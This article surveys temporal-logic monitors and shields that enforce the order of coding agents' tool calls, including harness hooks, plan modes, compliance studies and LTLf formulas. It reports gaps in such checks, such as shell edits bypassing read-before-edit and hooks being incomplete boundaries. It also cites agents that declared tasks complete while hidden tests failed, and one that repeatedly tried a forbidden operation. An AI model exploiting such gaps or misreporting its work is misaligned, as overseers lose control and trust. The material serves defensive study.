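# Enforcing the order of actions in coding agents with temporal-logic monitors

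## Coding agents, tool calls and rules about order

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software task by repeatedly calling tools and reading their results. Users often care about the order of those calls as well as the finished code. For example, they may want a plan before the first change, or a passing test run before a commit. Temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing the order of events, can state these requirements exactly. A program can then check the agent's calls against them as the agent works, and block a call that comes too early. Most measurements of this kind of enforcement come from customer-service, office and synthetic tasks, and few come from software work.

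### How a coding agent works

A language model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions. On each turn, the harness sends the model the task, a description of the available tools and the history so far. The model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments, such as `read_file` with the path `src/dates.py`. The harness runs the tool, appends the result to the history and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call or the harness reaches a step limit. The recorded sequence of calls and results is called the trace. Many harnesses also let users add hooks, which are programs that the harness runs at fixed points in the loop. For example, a hook can run just before a tool call and block it.

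Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a small harness from scratch so that they could vary its parts one at a time. Its tool names serve well for an invented example. Suppose that a function called `parse_date` wrongly rejects 29 February, and a user asks the agent to fix it and commit the result. An orderly session might run like this:

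| Call | Tool and arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `update_plan`: find the parser, fix the leap-year check, run the tests | plan stored |
| 2 | `grep_text` for `parse_date` | matches in `src/dates.py` and `tests/test_dates.py` |
| 3 | `read_file` on `src/dates.py` | the whole file, with line numbers |
| 4 | `edit_file` on `src/dates.py`: accept every year divisible by four | a diff of the change |
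| 5 | `bash`: `pytest tests/test_dates.py` | one failure, for the year 1900 |
| 6 | `edit_file` on `src/dates.py`: handle century years | a diff of the change |
| 7 | `bash`: `pytest tests/test_dates.py` | all tests pass |
| 8 | `bash`: `git commit -am "Accept 29 February"` | commit created |

The model then writes a short summary with no tool call, and the run ends. If it had committed straight after call 6, the repository would contain the same code, and nobody could tell from the code that the tests had never run on it.

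### Four rules about order

An ordering rule is a requirement on which actions must come before or after which others. The session above keeps all four of these:

1. Plan before the first edit.
2. Read a file before editing that file.
3. Commit only if the tests have passed since the last edit.
4. Do not finish with untested edits.

The planning rule and the reading rule look alike, but a monitor has to track different information for each. For the planning rule, it only needs to record whether a plan has appeared yet. The reading rule needs a separate record for every file, because having read `src/dates.py` doesn't permit the agent to edit `src/calendar.py`, and nobody knows in advance which files a task will touch.

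The commit rule can switch back and forth, allowing a commit after a pass and forbidding it again after the next edit. The rule also depends on results, not only on requests. Calls 5 and 7 are identical commands, so the monitor can distinguish the failure from the pass only by the output.

An agent breaks the finishing rule if it stops without running a test after its last edit. No tool call can break the rule. A failing test run still satisfies it, since the rule requires a test run but not a passing one. An agent that cannot fix the bug may therefore stop and report the failure. All four rules translate into short formulas of temporal logic.

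### Telling, scoring and enforcing

Suppose the agent is about to commit straight after call 6. There are three quite different things its user might have done about that.

The easiest way to enforce an order is to state the rule in the agent's instructions. Fan and colleagues handle planning this way. Their prompt requires the model's first action on any non-trivial task to be a call to `update_plan`, and a reminder repeats the request on the first turn. The harness does not reject an edit made without a plan. How often agents follow such instructions has to be measured. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), who present *YUL*, a tool that keeps coding agents from declaring outdated software packages, write that for their problem, asking in the prompt sometimes works but never gives a guarantee.

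The user might instead score the trace after the run ends. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, a rule language for agent traces, illustrate what this adds to checking the answer. They compare two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. In one run, the agent searches, reads a file and then answers. In the other, it gives the same answer from memory, without any retrieval calls. Checking the answers gives both runs full marks, but checking the traces distinguishes them. The AgentLTL score is the weighted share of the rules that the trace satisfies, so it measures compliance rather than whether the agent solved the task. Scoring can judge every rule, including the finishing rule, because the run has ended, but it comes too late to prevent the untested commit.

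Or the user might enforce the rule before the call runs. In the online mode of AgentLTL, the software appends the proposed call to the calls so far, checks the lengthened trace, and lets the call run only if it definitively violates no enforceable rule. A commit after call 6 would fail that check. The finishing rule would not fail at any point along the way, since a test run might always still come, and Elkoussy and Perez leave rules of that sort to the scoring afterwards. (They call the enforcement layer itself a "harness", a narrower use of the word than is usual for coding agents.)

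A monitor is a program that reads the trace step by step and reports whether a rule is broken, satisfied or still undecided. A shield is a monitor that also intervenes so that the actions the harness carries out follow the rule.

Temporal logic and runtime verification are both older than coding agents. Amir Pnueli proposed temporal logic as a language for reasoning about programs in 1977, and people first used it mainly to prove things about a system before running it. Runtime verification, which took shape as a field around 2000, checks only the current run. In 2015 Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced shield synthesis, an algorithm that turns a temporal-logic rule into a component that corrects a system's outputs whenever they would break the rule. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning in 2017 and 2018, to keep a program from taking unsafe actions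 while it learns by trial and error. Work on language-model agents came later. Elkoussy and Perez trace their own language to Pnueli and to DECLARE, a 2007 framework for rules about business processes. They also list several recent systems that intercept an agent's tool calls, and judge that these offer only limited reasoning about order across many steps.

### The order that harnesses already enforce

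Everyday coding tools already enforce some ordering rules in plain code, without temporal logic. The clearest case is the rule that an agent must read a file before editing it. The harness of Fan and colleagues keeps a record for each file and rejects an edit to an existing file unless the model has read the whole file in the current session. A read stops after 2,000 lines by default, so the agent must request a larger read before it can edit a longer file. The harness also compares a hash of the file's content, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the content does, to detect whether something else has modified the file since the read. It updates its record after a successful edit, so call 6 in the example needs no new read. The model receives a rejection as an ordinary tool result and can respond by reading the file.

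The check covers only the file tools, so an equivalent change made through the shell, with `sed` for instance, bypasses the record. Fan and colleagues also ran their agents with the shell as the only general tool, which removes the check altogether. Nemotron-3 550B, the largest model they tested, solved 69.4% of the 500 real GitHub issues in SWE-Bench Verified this way, compared with 65.8% with the file tools, and cost less than half as much to run. Mistral-Medium-3.5 fell from 68.6% to 45.4%, so the advantage doesn't extend to every model. For some strong models, though, developers have a practical reason to drop the file tools, and the check with them.

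Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar rule. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, versions before 2.1.208 refused any edit to a file that the model had not read in the conversation or that had changed on disk since the read. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models must still read first. Newer models may now edit an unread file, provided that the Read tool is available and that reading the file would not have needed the user's permission. Claude Code also now allows edits to a file that has changed since the read, if the text to be replaced matches the current content exactly and unambiguously, which Anthropic says keeps the edit safe. The reading rule seems to have been partly a substitute for checking this match, and the developers could loosen the order once the edit tool checked it directly. A shield that enforced the stricter rule would block edits that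 Claude Code now allows.

The two harnesses define reading differently. In Claude Code, viewing a single file with `head` or `grep` satisfies the requirement, though both commands usually show only part of the file. Fan and colleagues' harness accepts only a complete read through `read_file`. The same session could therefore follow the rule in one harness and break it in the other.

Plan modes come closest to the rule about planning before the first edit, but they have not always been enforced. *What is plan mode* (2025) reports that one coding agent's plan mode amounted to a short predefined prompt and left the file-editing tool available. Several products now enforce plan mode in code. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) describes a read-only mode that restricts Google's agent to a subset of its tools. Google's *Plan Mode* explains that a built-in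 policy file enforces the restriction and that users can customize the rules. Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves a plan, though Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* notes an exception for sessions in which the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks.

xAI's agent rejects every edit tool until approval, except on the plan file itself, and does so even if the user has set it to approve everything automatically. But xAI's *Plan Mode* is frank about two gaps: the shell can still write files, and the restriction does not extend to subagents, the helper agents that the main one starts. Compared with the bare rule, plan modes ask for more, since a person must approve the plan. They also ask for less, because the order binds only while the mode is on. In Claude Code one keystroke leaves the mode with no plan approved.

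For any other order, users have to write a hook. Claude Code runs its pre-call hook after the model has composed a call and before the call executes. The hook receives the tool's name and arguments and can return a denial with a reason, which the harness shows to the model. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the usual permission checks still apply if the hook returns nothing. The YUL tool uses this hook to look up each package version that the agent is about to declare. It blocks an outdated version and names the current release. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote an outdated version in 42 of the runs with the hook, and 39 of those ended on the latest release. YUL's rule is about the content of a single call, not the order of calls, but these runs do show a coding agent correcting its work after a denial.

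Hooks can also fail to block a forbidden action. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Hooks* described the pre-call hook of Codex, the company's coding agent, as "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", because the agent can often do equivalent work through another tool. If a hook returns a field that Codex does not support at that point, Codex reports an error and runs the call anyway. The finishing rule needs a different kind of hook, because finishing involves no call to block. Gemini CLI has such a hook. According to Google's *Gemini CLI hooks*, a hook that exits with code 2 can abort a tool call, a turn or a stop, and its error text becomes the reason for the rejection.

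A pre-call hook receives the details of only one call, and the `git commit` of call 8 looks the same whether or not call 7 happened. The hook's author therefore has to record information between calls or search the session's transcript. OpenAI passes the transcript's path to every hook but warns that its format may change. A marker file and a few lines of script would be enough for the planning rule alone. The record-keeping gets harder with a separate record for every file and a test result that expires at the next edit, and a mistake in it may go unnoticed until the hook allows a forbidden call. A monitor generated from a formula handles this record-keeping.

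## How far coding agents follow an order they are only told to follow

A monitor is worth building only if agents break the order of actions that their users write down. Users usually write it in a rules file, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which the harness adds to the prompt at the start of a session. According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code places the file directly after its system prompt and adds a statement that these instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior". OpenAI's Codex CLI also passes the file to the model in a user message, so in both tools the rule is only text.

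Finished code gives little evidence about the order in which an agent acted. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared the instructions in 621 versions of agent instruction files with 6,541 commits that agents made in 268 repositories. They included only instructions for which the changed files could show whether the agent had obeyed. Agents followed these instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others essentially never. The study excluded instructions about which commands to run and when, so it does not measure whether agents follow a required order.

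To study the order of an agent's actions, researchers need traces, which record those actions in sequence. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 21,120 traces from SWE-agent, a research harness for fixing reported software issues.

### Scoring a trace against a plan

SWE-agent's prompt contains a four-phase plan. In navigation, the agent searches for and reads the relevant files. In reproduction, it writes a new test that fails because of the bug. It then patches the code, and in validation it runs the reproduction test and further new tests. The harness does not enforce this plan, which Liu and colleagues call "advisory".

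They ran four models on all of SWE-bench Verified: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026. Each model worked under eight settings:

- the standard plan
- no plan
- the plan without reproduction
- the plan without validation
- the plan with the repository's existing tests run at the start and again at the end
- the plan with a summary of changes at the end
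- the plan with the patch moved ahead of reproduction
- the standard plan, repeated every five steps

An automatic pipeline assigns each action to a phase, and three scores compare the trace with the plan. Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur at least once. Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of distinct phases planned or performed. If the plan has four phases, one unplanned phase lowers fidelity to 4/5, no matter how often the agent performs it.

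The order score uses the step at which each planned phase first occurs. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an agent spent four steps on reproduction before reading any code. Listed in the order of the plan (navigation, reproduction, patch, validation), the first occurrences are [5, 1, 8, 10]. The longest increasing subsequence, [1, 8, 10], has three entries, and dividing by the four planned phases gives an order score of 3/4. Overall compliance is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so this run gets about 0.91 if it did nothing outside the plan.

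Under the same formulas, skipping phases lowers compliance more than swapping them. A run that goes straight from navigation to a patch and then stops has a coverage of 1/2 and an order score of 1/2, because a missing phase lowers both. Its overall compliance is at most 0.63.

The order score also ignores later occurrences of a phase. An agent that goes through all four phases in order, then patches the code again and stops, gets a perfect score even though it has broken the rule against finishing with untested edits. The score suits rules about the first time something happens, such as "plan before the first edit", but it cannot detect a violation of the commit rule, where each new edit invalidates the earlier test result.

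### Agents skipped phases more than they swapped them

The pairs below give the four models' average scores on SWE-bench Verified under the standard plan, first for solved issues and then for unsolved ones.

| Model | Issues solved | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.75 / 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.83 / 0.81 |
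| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.73 / 0.68 | 0.69 / 0.63 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.76 / 0.72 |
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.92 / 0.90 |

A skipped phase lowers the coverage and order scores by the same amount, so the gap between them shows how much reordering took place. There is no gap for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which performed their phases in order when they didn't skip them. For the two DeepSeek models the gap is 0.04 or 0.05. One displaced phase lowers a run's order score by 0.25, so perhaps one run in five or six had a phase out of place, typically reproduction before navigation.

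Skipping steps was much more common. Every model except Devstral-small tended to skip reproduction. GPT-5 mini skipped it mostly on easier issues, where the report often gave enough information to find the bug, and followed the plan more closely on harder ones. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini had lower fidelity scores because they often ran the repository's existing tests, which the plan doesn't mention. This is sensible practice, so a lower compliance score need not mean worse work.

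On SWE-bench Pro, whose issues are harder and less likely to have appeared in training data, compliance was 13% lower on average across the settings. The agents gave up early on writing reproduction tests, and the DeepSeek models in particular alternated between navigation and patching without reaching validation. The comparison uses only 31 issues, which Liu and colleagues chose because at least one model could solve them under the standard plan.

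### What happened when the plan changed

Without a plan, all four models solved fewer issues. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini lost little because they mostly followed the same steps anyway, though GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the issue. The DeepSeek models mostly just navigated the code and wrote a patch. DeepSeek-R1's success fell the most, although it had followed the plan least closely of the four on unsolved issues. A plan can apparently help an agent that does not follow it closely.

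Agents did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. When Liu and colleagues deleted only the reproduction phase, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini succeeded notably less often, and both wrote reproduction tests less consistently than they had with no plan. Leaving a step out of a list seems to prompt agents to skip it, which matters to anyone who writes a short list of ordered steps in a rules file. Deleting the validation phase hurt GPT-5 mini badly because it relied on that phase to catch and fix its wrong patches. The success of DeepSeek-V3, which tended to skip validation anyway, fell only a little.

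DeepSeek-R1's results under the altered plans are hard to interpret because repeated malformed tool calls ended many of its runs. This happened in 349 cases when the reproduction step was deleted and in 413 when a harmless summary was added at the end. These failures reflect the model's trouble with the tool format more than the quality of the plans, so the evidence against incomplete plans comes mainly from the other models.

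Adding phases early in the plan could also hurt. Running the existing tests first made almost no difference to Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which already ran them, but DeepSeek-V3 solved fewer issues, probably because long test output led it to start fixing the test environment before it had found the bug. The summary at the end barely affected the three models other than DeepSeek-R1.

Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised success for all four models. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan loses influence as file contents and error messages pile up after it, and that the reminders bring the agent back when it gets sidetracked. But compliance with the plan hardly improved. DeepSeek-V3's overall compliance score on solved issues rose from 0.83 to 0.85, while GPT-5 mini's and Devstral-small's stayed almost the same. DeepSeek-R1's score on unsolved issues fell from 0.72 to 0.42.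 Closer adherence to the plan's phases can therefore explain little of the increase in success.

### Does following the plan cause success?

Solved runs are often more compliant than unsolved ones, but this varies by model. The difference is statistically significant for Devstral-small (p = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.032), but not for DeepSeek-V3 (p = 0.60). For GPT-5 mini, solved runs are less compliant, though this difference is not significant either (p = 0.285).

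These correlations can't show that compliance causes success, because the difficulty of an issue affects both. GPT-5 mini, for example, tends to skip reproduction on easy issues. Failure may also lower compliance, since an agent that never finds a plausible patch may run out of steps before it validates anything.

Liu and colleagues changed the prompt experimentally, so their results show that the wording of a plan affects success. The results do not isolate the effect of following the plan, because the agents could ignore it. Liu and colleagues never enforced the plan in any setting, so they did not test what would happen if a program held the agents to the order.

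Liu and colleagues' most useful evidence on that question comes from issues that agents solved only without a plan. GPT-5 mini had 34 of these, Devstral-small 28, DeepSeek-V3 23 and DeepSeek-R1 11. Many were luck, since the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. They therefore ran the standard plan three times and kept only the issues with the same outcome each time. That left 4 issues for GPT-5 mini, 16 for Devstral-small, 4 for DeepSeek-V3 and 7 for DeepSeek-R1.

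When Liu and colleagues read these traces, they found the same pattern for every model. The plan told the agent to reproduce the bug first, and the agent wrote an incorrect test. It then patched the code, saw the test fail, patched again, and stayed stuck in this loop. Without the plan, the same model skipped reproduction and wrote the correct patch. They suspect that the model may have remembered some of these patches from training, which would make the successes less impressive.

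Faulty reproduction tests are a problem either way, and enforcement could make it worse. A shield that requires a reproduction test before the first edit can check that a test exists but not that it is correct. If the shield also allows a commit only after all tests pass, an agent whose correct patch fails a faulty test cannot commit until it fixes or deletes the test.

### Habit can look like obedience

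Devstral-small's order score of 0.99 on solved issues looks like excellent instruction following. The reordered plan suggests otherwise. Told to patch first and write the reproduction test afterwards, Devstral-small kept reproducing first. Its coverage on solved issues was still 0.99 but its order score was 0.75, which is what one displaced phase in practically every run would give. It had been following its own habit, and the standard plan happened to match. (The reordering suited DeepSeek-V3 slightly better, with 196 issues solved instead of 191, but the advantage vanished once Liu and colleagues allowed for chance.)

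Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this problem in *Harness-IF*. They tested 12 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 60 multi-turn coding tasks and scored every applicable rule separately. They also ran tasks with the rule withheld to see what models do by default. The models followed 72.1% to 85.9% of all rules, but 66.1% to 78.6% of rules that opposed the usual default. Every model did worse on those rules, by 5.8 points on average.

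Rules about workflow, such as a required check after implementation, made up 26.3% of the failures, largely because the benchmark contains many of them. Their pass rate was middling. Across all rules, the agent did too little in 77.1% of failures, again mainly because most of the rules demand an action. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because a language model took part in 86.8% of the verdicts, and a different judge agreed with it on only 62.1% of a small sample. But the drop on rules that oppose a default also appeared, and was larger, in the part of the benchmark that programs scored without a judge.

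### Agents depart from their own plans too

An agent might follow a plan more faithfully if it wrote the plan itself for the task at hand. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* with three newer models on four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. The model first chose a planning style and wrote a plan. An ordinary agent loop then received the plan as text and proceeded one step at a time. A run counted as keeping its plan if every step that the checking program could score appeared in the declared order, regardless of how many other actions came between them.

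On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept its plan in 25.4% of runs, Qwen3.6-35B in 23.5% and Gemma-4-26B in 12.1%. Rates were lower for longer plans, at 13% to 26% for four or five steps and 4% to 16% for six or seven. Part of this drop comes from the strict definition of keeping a plan, because a longer plan has more steps to miss. The exact figures are less reliable than the finding that rates are low, because the checking program is rough. On a sample of household tasks, it agreed only modestly with human annotators, though they agreed with each other hardly any better.

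Oota and colleagues then built a separate executor for each style of planning, so that the program controlled the sequence of steps. Here is the share of issues solved on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | No declared plan | Plan given as text | Executor for the declared style |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.7% | 12.6% | 25.7% |

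Giving the plan as text helped only one of the three models, while imposing its structure helped all three, though it helped the strongest least. The gains from imposing structure can't be credited to order alone, because the executors differ in other ways. One replans after each step, another hands subgoals to separate workers, and a third tries several plans and picks the best result.

The executor closest to plain enforcement writes a fixed plan and follows it without revision. When Oota and colleagues used it for every issue, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 37.2% of them, barely more than when it was given the plan as text and slightly less than with no plan. The two weaker models gained more, reaching 30.3% and 24.7%. Strictly following an early plan may therefore help a capable agent less, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

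### A rules file and four current agents

Shipped coding agents with newer models may behave differently from research harnesses. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, Codex CLI with GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. The agents extended small web services, each in three steps, and hidden tests checked the work. Some runs had no rules file, some had a 278-word rules file, and some had a neutral text of about the same length.

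Three agents scored almost the same with the rules file as without it, but Codex CLI fell from 99.0% of hidden tests passed to 67.7% because it obeyed one of the rules. That rule required a special key for any operation that a client might retry, so that a repeated request has no second effect. The file also required agents to implement exactly what the task asks and to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. The other three agents followed the task, but Codex CLI demanded the key on operations where the task had not mentioned one, and the hidden tests never sent it.

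Most of the file concerned the content of the code, but two results bear on order. Dhuri could read the sequence of commands for Claude Code and Codex CLI, and in all 288 of their steps the agent ran the tests before its final message, with or without the rules file. This doesn't show that the agent ran the tests after its last edit, which the finishing rule would require. Passing tests also don't prove much about the result. In 11 of Codex CLI's 36 steps with the file, the agent reported the task complete and its own tests passed, but fewer than half of the hidden tests did. A shield for the commit rule would have allowed all 11 of these steps.

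In a separate set of runs, agents asked a person before a destructive action in 8 of 15 runs with the rules file, 9 of 15 with the neutral text and 11 of 15 with neither. An agent that neither asks nor acts has broken no rule, and no run completed a destructive call. But in one run with the rules file in its prompt, OpenCode sent seven requests to a forbidden operation, and a filter blocked all of them. Its final message then cited the file, noting that such a call needs a second person's confirmation, which it did not have.

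Dhuri worked alone, ran each combination just once, and had only 15 runs per condition in the tests of forbidden actions. Because of a mistake in the run script, the filter was always on both in the runs with the rules file and in those with no file, so the study cannot show whether the file changes what an agent does without the filter.

### Which orders are worth enforcing

Whether to enforce an order depends on more than how often agents break it. Agents often ignore the order to reproduce a bug before patching it, but this order is a poor candidate for enforcement because reproduction is difficult, a bad reproduction can trap the agent, and skipping the step is sometimes better. Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance as a signal, for instance to trigger a reminder when an agent drifts, and advise against maximizing it. For orders of this kind, a reminder seems safer than enforcement.

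The case for enforcing an order is much stronger where the required step is easy to perform and a violation is harmful or hard to notice afterwards. Confirmation before a destructive call is the clearest example, since one early call can do the damage even if violations are rare on average. The commit rule is justified in a similar way, because a violation leaves no trace in the code. None of these studies measured how often agents break the commit rule.

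Finishing only after a test run is closer to what current agents already do. A shield for that rule might rarely need to intervene, which would keep its overhead low but also limit its benefit. The same probably holds for the loosest form of reading before editing, since navigation appeared consistently in Liu and colleagues' traces even without a plan. Phase scores don't show whether agents read each particular file before editing it.

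On this evidence, planning before the first edit is the weakest of the four rules. A shield can ensure that a plan exists before the agent changes anything, but Oota and colleagues' results suggest that the agent will then usually depart from it. A user who cares about the plan's steps would have to enforce them too, which would leave the agent less free to revise a plan that turns out to be wrong.

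## Writing ordering rules in temporal logic

A user who has chosen an order still has to state it precisely enough for a program to check. A colleague would understand "Commit only if the tests have passed since the last edit", but the rule doesn't specify what happens if a later test run fails or if the agent has edited nothing. To write the rule in linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf), the user has to settle such questions. LTLf adapts linear temporal logic, which Pnueli designed for programs that may run forever, to runs that end, as an agent's session does.

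### Steps and propositions

An LTLf formula is built from propositions, each of which is true or false at each step of the trace. The four rules use seven propositions: `plan`, `read`, `edit`, `test`, `tests_pass`, `commit` and `finish`. In the session that repaired `parse_date`, `edit` is true at step 4, `test` and `tests_pass` are both true at step 7, and none of the seven is true at step 2, which is a search.

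The designer of a monitor chooses what counts as a step. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a monitor that treats each tool call together with its result as one step. This suits the four rules, but a formula meant to stop a call before it runs can depend only on the request and on the results of earlier calls. For example, the monitor can check in advance whether a call is a commit, but not whether a test run will pass.

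The agent's final message must also count as a step, because the finishing rule applies to it. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), a shield for agents that follow written procedures such as a company's travel rules, treats the end of a run as a call named `done`. In the formulas below, the final message is the last step and makes `finish` true.

### Operators that look forward

A formula is true or false at a given step, and a trace satisfies the formula if it is true at the first step. Propositions combine with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then). An "if … then" formula is true wherever its condition is false, so `edit → plan` is true at every step that isn't an edit. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), define the operators that connect different steps. Here φ and ψ stand for any formulas:

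- `X φ` (next): there is a next step, and φ is true there.
- `F φ` (eventually): φ is true at this step or a later one.
- `G φ` (always): φ is true at this step and every later one.
- `φ U ψ` (until): ψ is true at this step or a later one, and φ is true at every step from now until just before that one.

The formula "φ until ψ" does not require φ to hold at the step where ψ becomes true, and if ψ is true now, φ does not have to hold at all. The two sides are easy to confuse, and De Giacomo and Vardi swap them in their informal explanation, although their formal definition has them in the usual order.

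Until also requires ψ to happen at some point. Weak until, `φ W ψ`, removes that requirement. It is true if `φ U ψ` is true or if φ stays true to the end of the trace.

Some formulas mean something different on finite traces. On an infinite trace, `G F test` means that tests run infinitely often. On a finite trace, it means only that the last step is a test, because no later step could contain one. If the last step is the agent's final message, no session can satisfy the formula. A user who wants regular testing can instead write `G(edit → F test)`, which requires a test run at some point after every edit.

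### Operators that look back

A rule about permission usually concerns the past: the agent may do this now because it did that earlier. De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, in *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2020), set out the mirror images of the forward operators:

- `Y φ` (before): there is a previous step, and φ was true there.
- `O φ` (once): φ is true at this step or was true at an earlier one.
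- `H φ` (historically): φ is true at this step and was true at every earlier one.
- `φ S ψ` (since): ψ is true now or was true at an earlier step, and φ has been true at every step after that one, including the present step.

The commit rule becomes `G(commit → (¬edit S tests_pass))`. Whenever the agent commits, a test run has passed and no edit has happened since. To check it by hand, take a session of five steps in which the agent makes a last change after its tests have passed:

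| Step | Call | `tests_pass` | `¬edit` | `¬edit S tests_pass` | `commit → (¬edit S tests_pass)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `update_plan` | no | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | `edit_file` | no | no | no | yes |
| 3 | `pytest`, all pass | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | `edit_file` | no | no | no | yes |
| 5 | `git commit` | no | yes | no | no |

The "since" column can be filled in from the top. An entry is yes if `tests_pass` is true at that step, or if `¬edit` is true at that step and the entry above is yes. The pass at step 3 turns the column to yes, and the edit at step 4 turns it back to no. Step 5 is not an edit, but the entry above it is no, so it is also no. In the last column, the first four steps are yes because they are not commits. `G` requires a yes in every row, so the trace breaks the rule at step 5. If step 4 had been a `read_file` call, the yes from step 3 would have carried through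 to the commit and the trace would have satisfied the rule.

The backward operators add no expressive power. De Giacomo and colleagues show that every formula about the past has an equivalent about the future. For the commit rule, one equivalent is `(¬commit W tests_pass) ∧ G(edit → (¬commit W tests_pass))`. It forbids commits until the tests first pass and, after every edit, until they next pass. This formula is still readable, but the best known method for automatic translation may produce a formula that is triple-exponentially larger in the worst case. It therefore makes sense to write each rule directly in the direction that suits it.

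### The planning rule and its near misses

The planning rule has a short form in either direction:

- `(¬edit) W plan`
- `G(edit → O plan)`

The forward version forbids edits until a plan appears, so if no plan ever appears, the agent may never edit. The backward version requires that a plan exist whenever the agent edits. Anand and colleagues use both forms to write one of their travel rules, which requires the agent to check the distance before it books a train or a flight.

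Two other formulas look like reasonable translations but mean something else. One uses the strong until, `(¬edit) U plan`. The other comes from reading the rule as "no edits before the plan". Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a catalogue of formulas for common requirements, translates "P is false before R" as `F R → (¬P U R)`, which here gives `F plan → (¬edit U plan)`. Four kinds of session separate the three formulas:

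| Session | `¬edit W plan` | `¬edit U plan` | `F plan → (¬edit U plan)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans, then edits | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| Neither plans nor edits | satisfied | broken | satisfied |
| Edits and never plans | broken | broken | satisfied |
| Edits, then plans | broken | broken | broken |

The catalogue's formula is correct for what it describes, but it applies only if a plan eventually appears, so an agent could avoid it by never planning.

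The strong until fails in the opposite way. Suppose a user only asks where `parse_date` is defined. The agent searches, reads a file and answers. It needed no plan because it changed nothing, but the session violates the formula, which requires one. This mistake is easy to miss in testing because a monitor that only blocks tool calls treats strong and weak until alike. A missing plan might still come, so the two differ only when the run ends. If a shield also controls when the run can end, the strong version makes the agent write a plan before it can answer the question.

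AgentLTL's shorthand predicate `Before(plan, edit)` has the same problem. It compares the first plan with the first edit, and Elkoussy and Perez define it as false if either never occurs. It would therefore be false even when an agent plans and then decides that no edit is needed.

Sometimes a rule must require a step to happen in every run. One example from Xiao and colleagues requires an approval and forbids refunds before it. For the looser rule that a refund may come only after a policy check, they write `(¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund`, which is the "weak until" operator expressed with `U` and `G`.

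### Reading, committing and finishing

The reading rule needs a variable for the file:

`for every file f: G(edit(f) → O read(f))`

In this formula `edit(f)` means a change to an existing file, since an agent can't read a file before creating it. Without the variable, `G(edit → O read)` would allow an agent that had read only the README to edit every file in the repository. In other rules, leaving out the variable forbids too much. Anand and colleagues have a rule against flights on routes shorter than 500 km, and they note that if the monitor ignored the route, one short trip would ban flights on every route.

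Binding the variable correctly also depends on how the monitor compares names. Their software ignores case, which is sensible for city names. With file paths, it could treat `Utils.py` and `utils.py` as the same file on a case-sensitive file system.

A rule can also require that the agent's read of a file be up to date. Claude Code, for example, used to refuse an edit if the file had changed on disk since the agent read it. Replacing `O read(f)` with `¬changed(f) S read(f)` expresses this stricter rule. Here, `changed(f)` means that something other than the agent's edits has modified the file.

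The commit rule, `G(commit → (¬edit S tests_pass))`, allows a commit after a failed test run if an earlier run passed and the agent has made no edits since that pass. For example, the agent could run one test file, which passes, then run the whole suite, which fails, and then commit. The stricter rule `G(commit → ((¬edit ∧ ¬tests_fail) S tests_pass))` makes a failure cancel any earlier pass. Both rules require a passing test run even in sessions without edits. If a user changes some files by hand and asks the agent to commit them, the agent must still run the tests first, which is probably what the user wants.

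The finishing rule does need that exception:

`G(finish → ((¬edit S test) ∨ H ¬edit))`

The part in the outer brackets is a weak since. It is true if a test has run since the last edit, or if the agent has made no edits in the session. With `¬edit S test` alone, the agent would have to run the tests before it could answer a question about the code, even if it had edited nothing.

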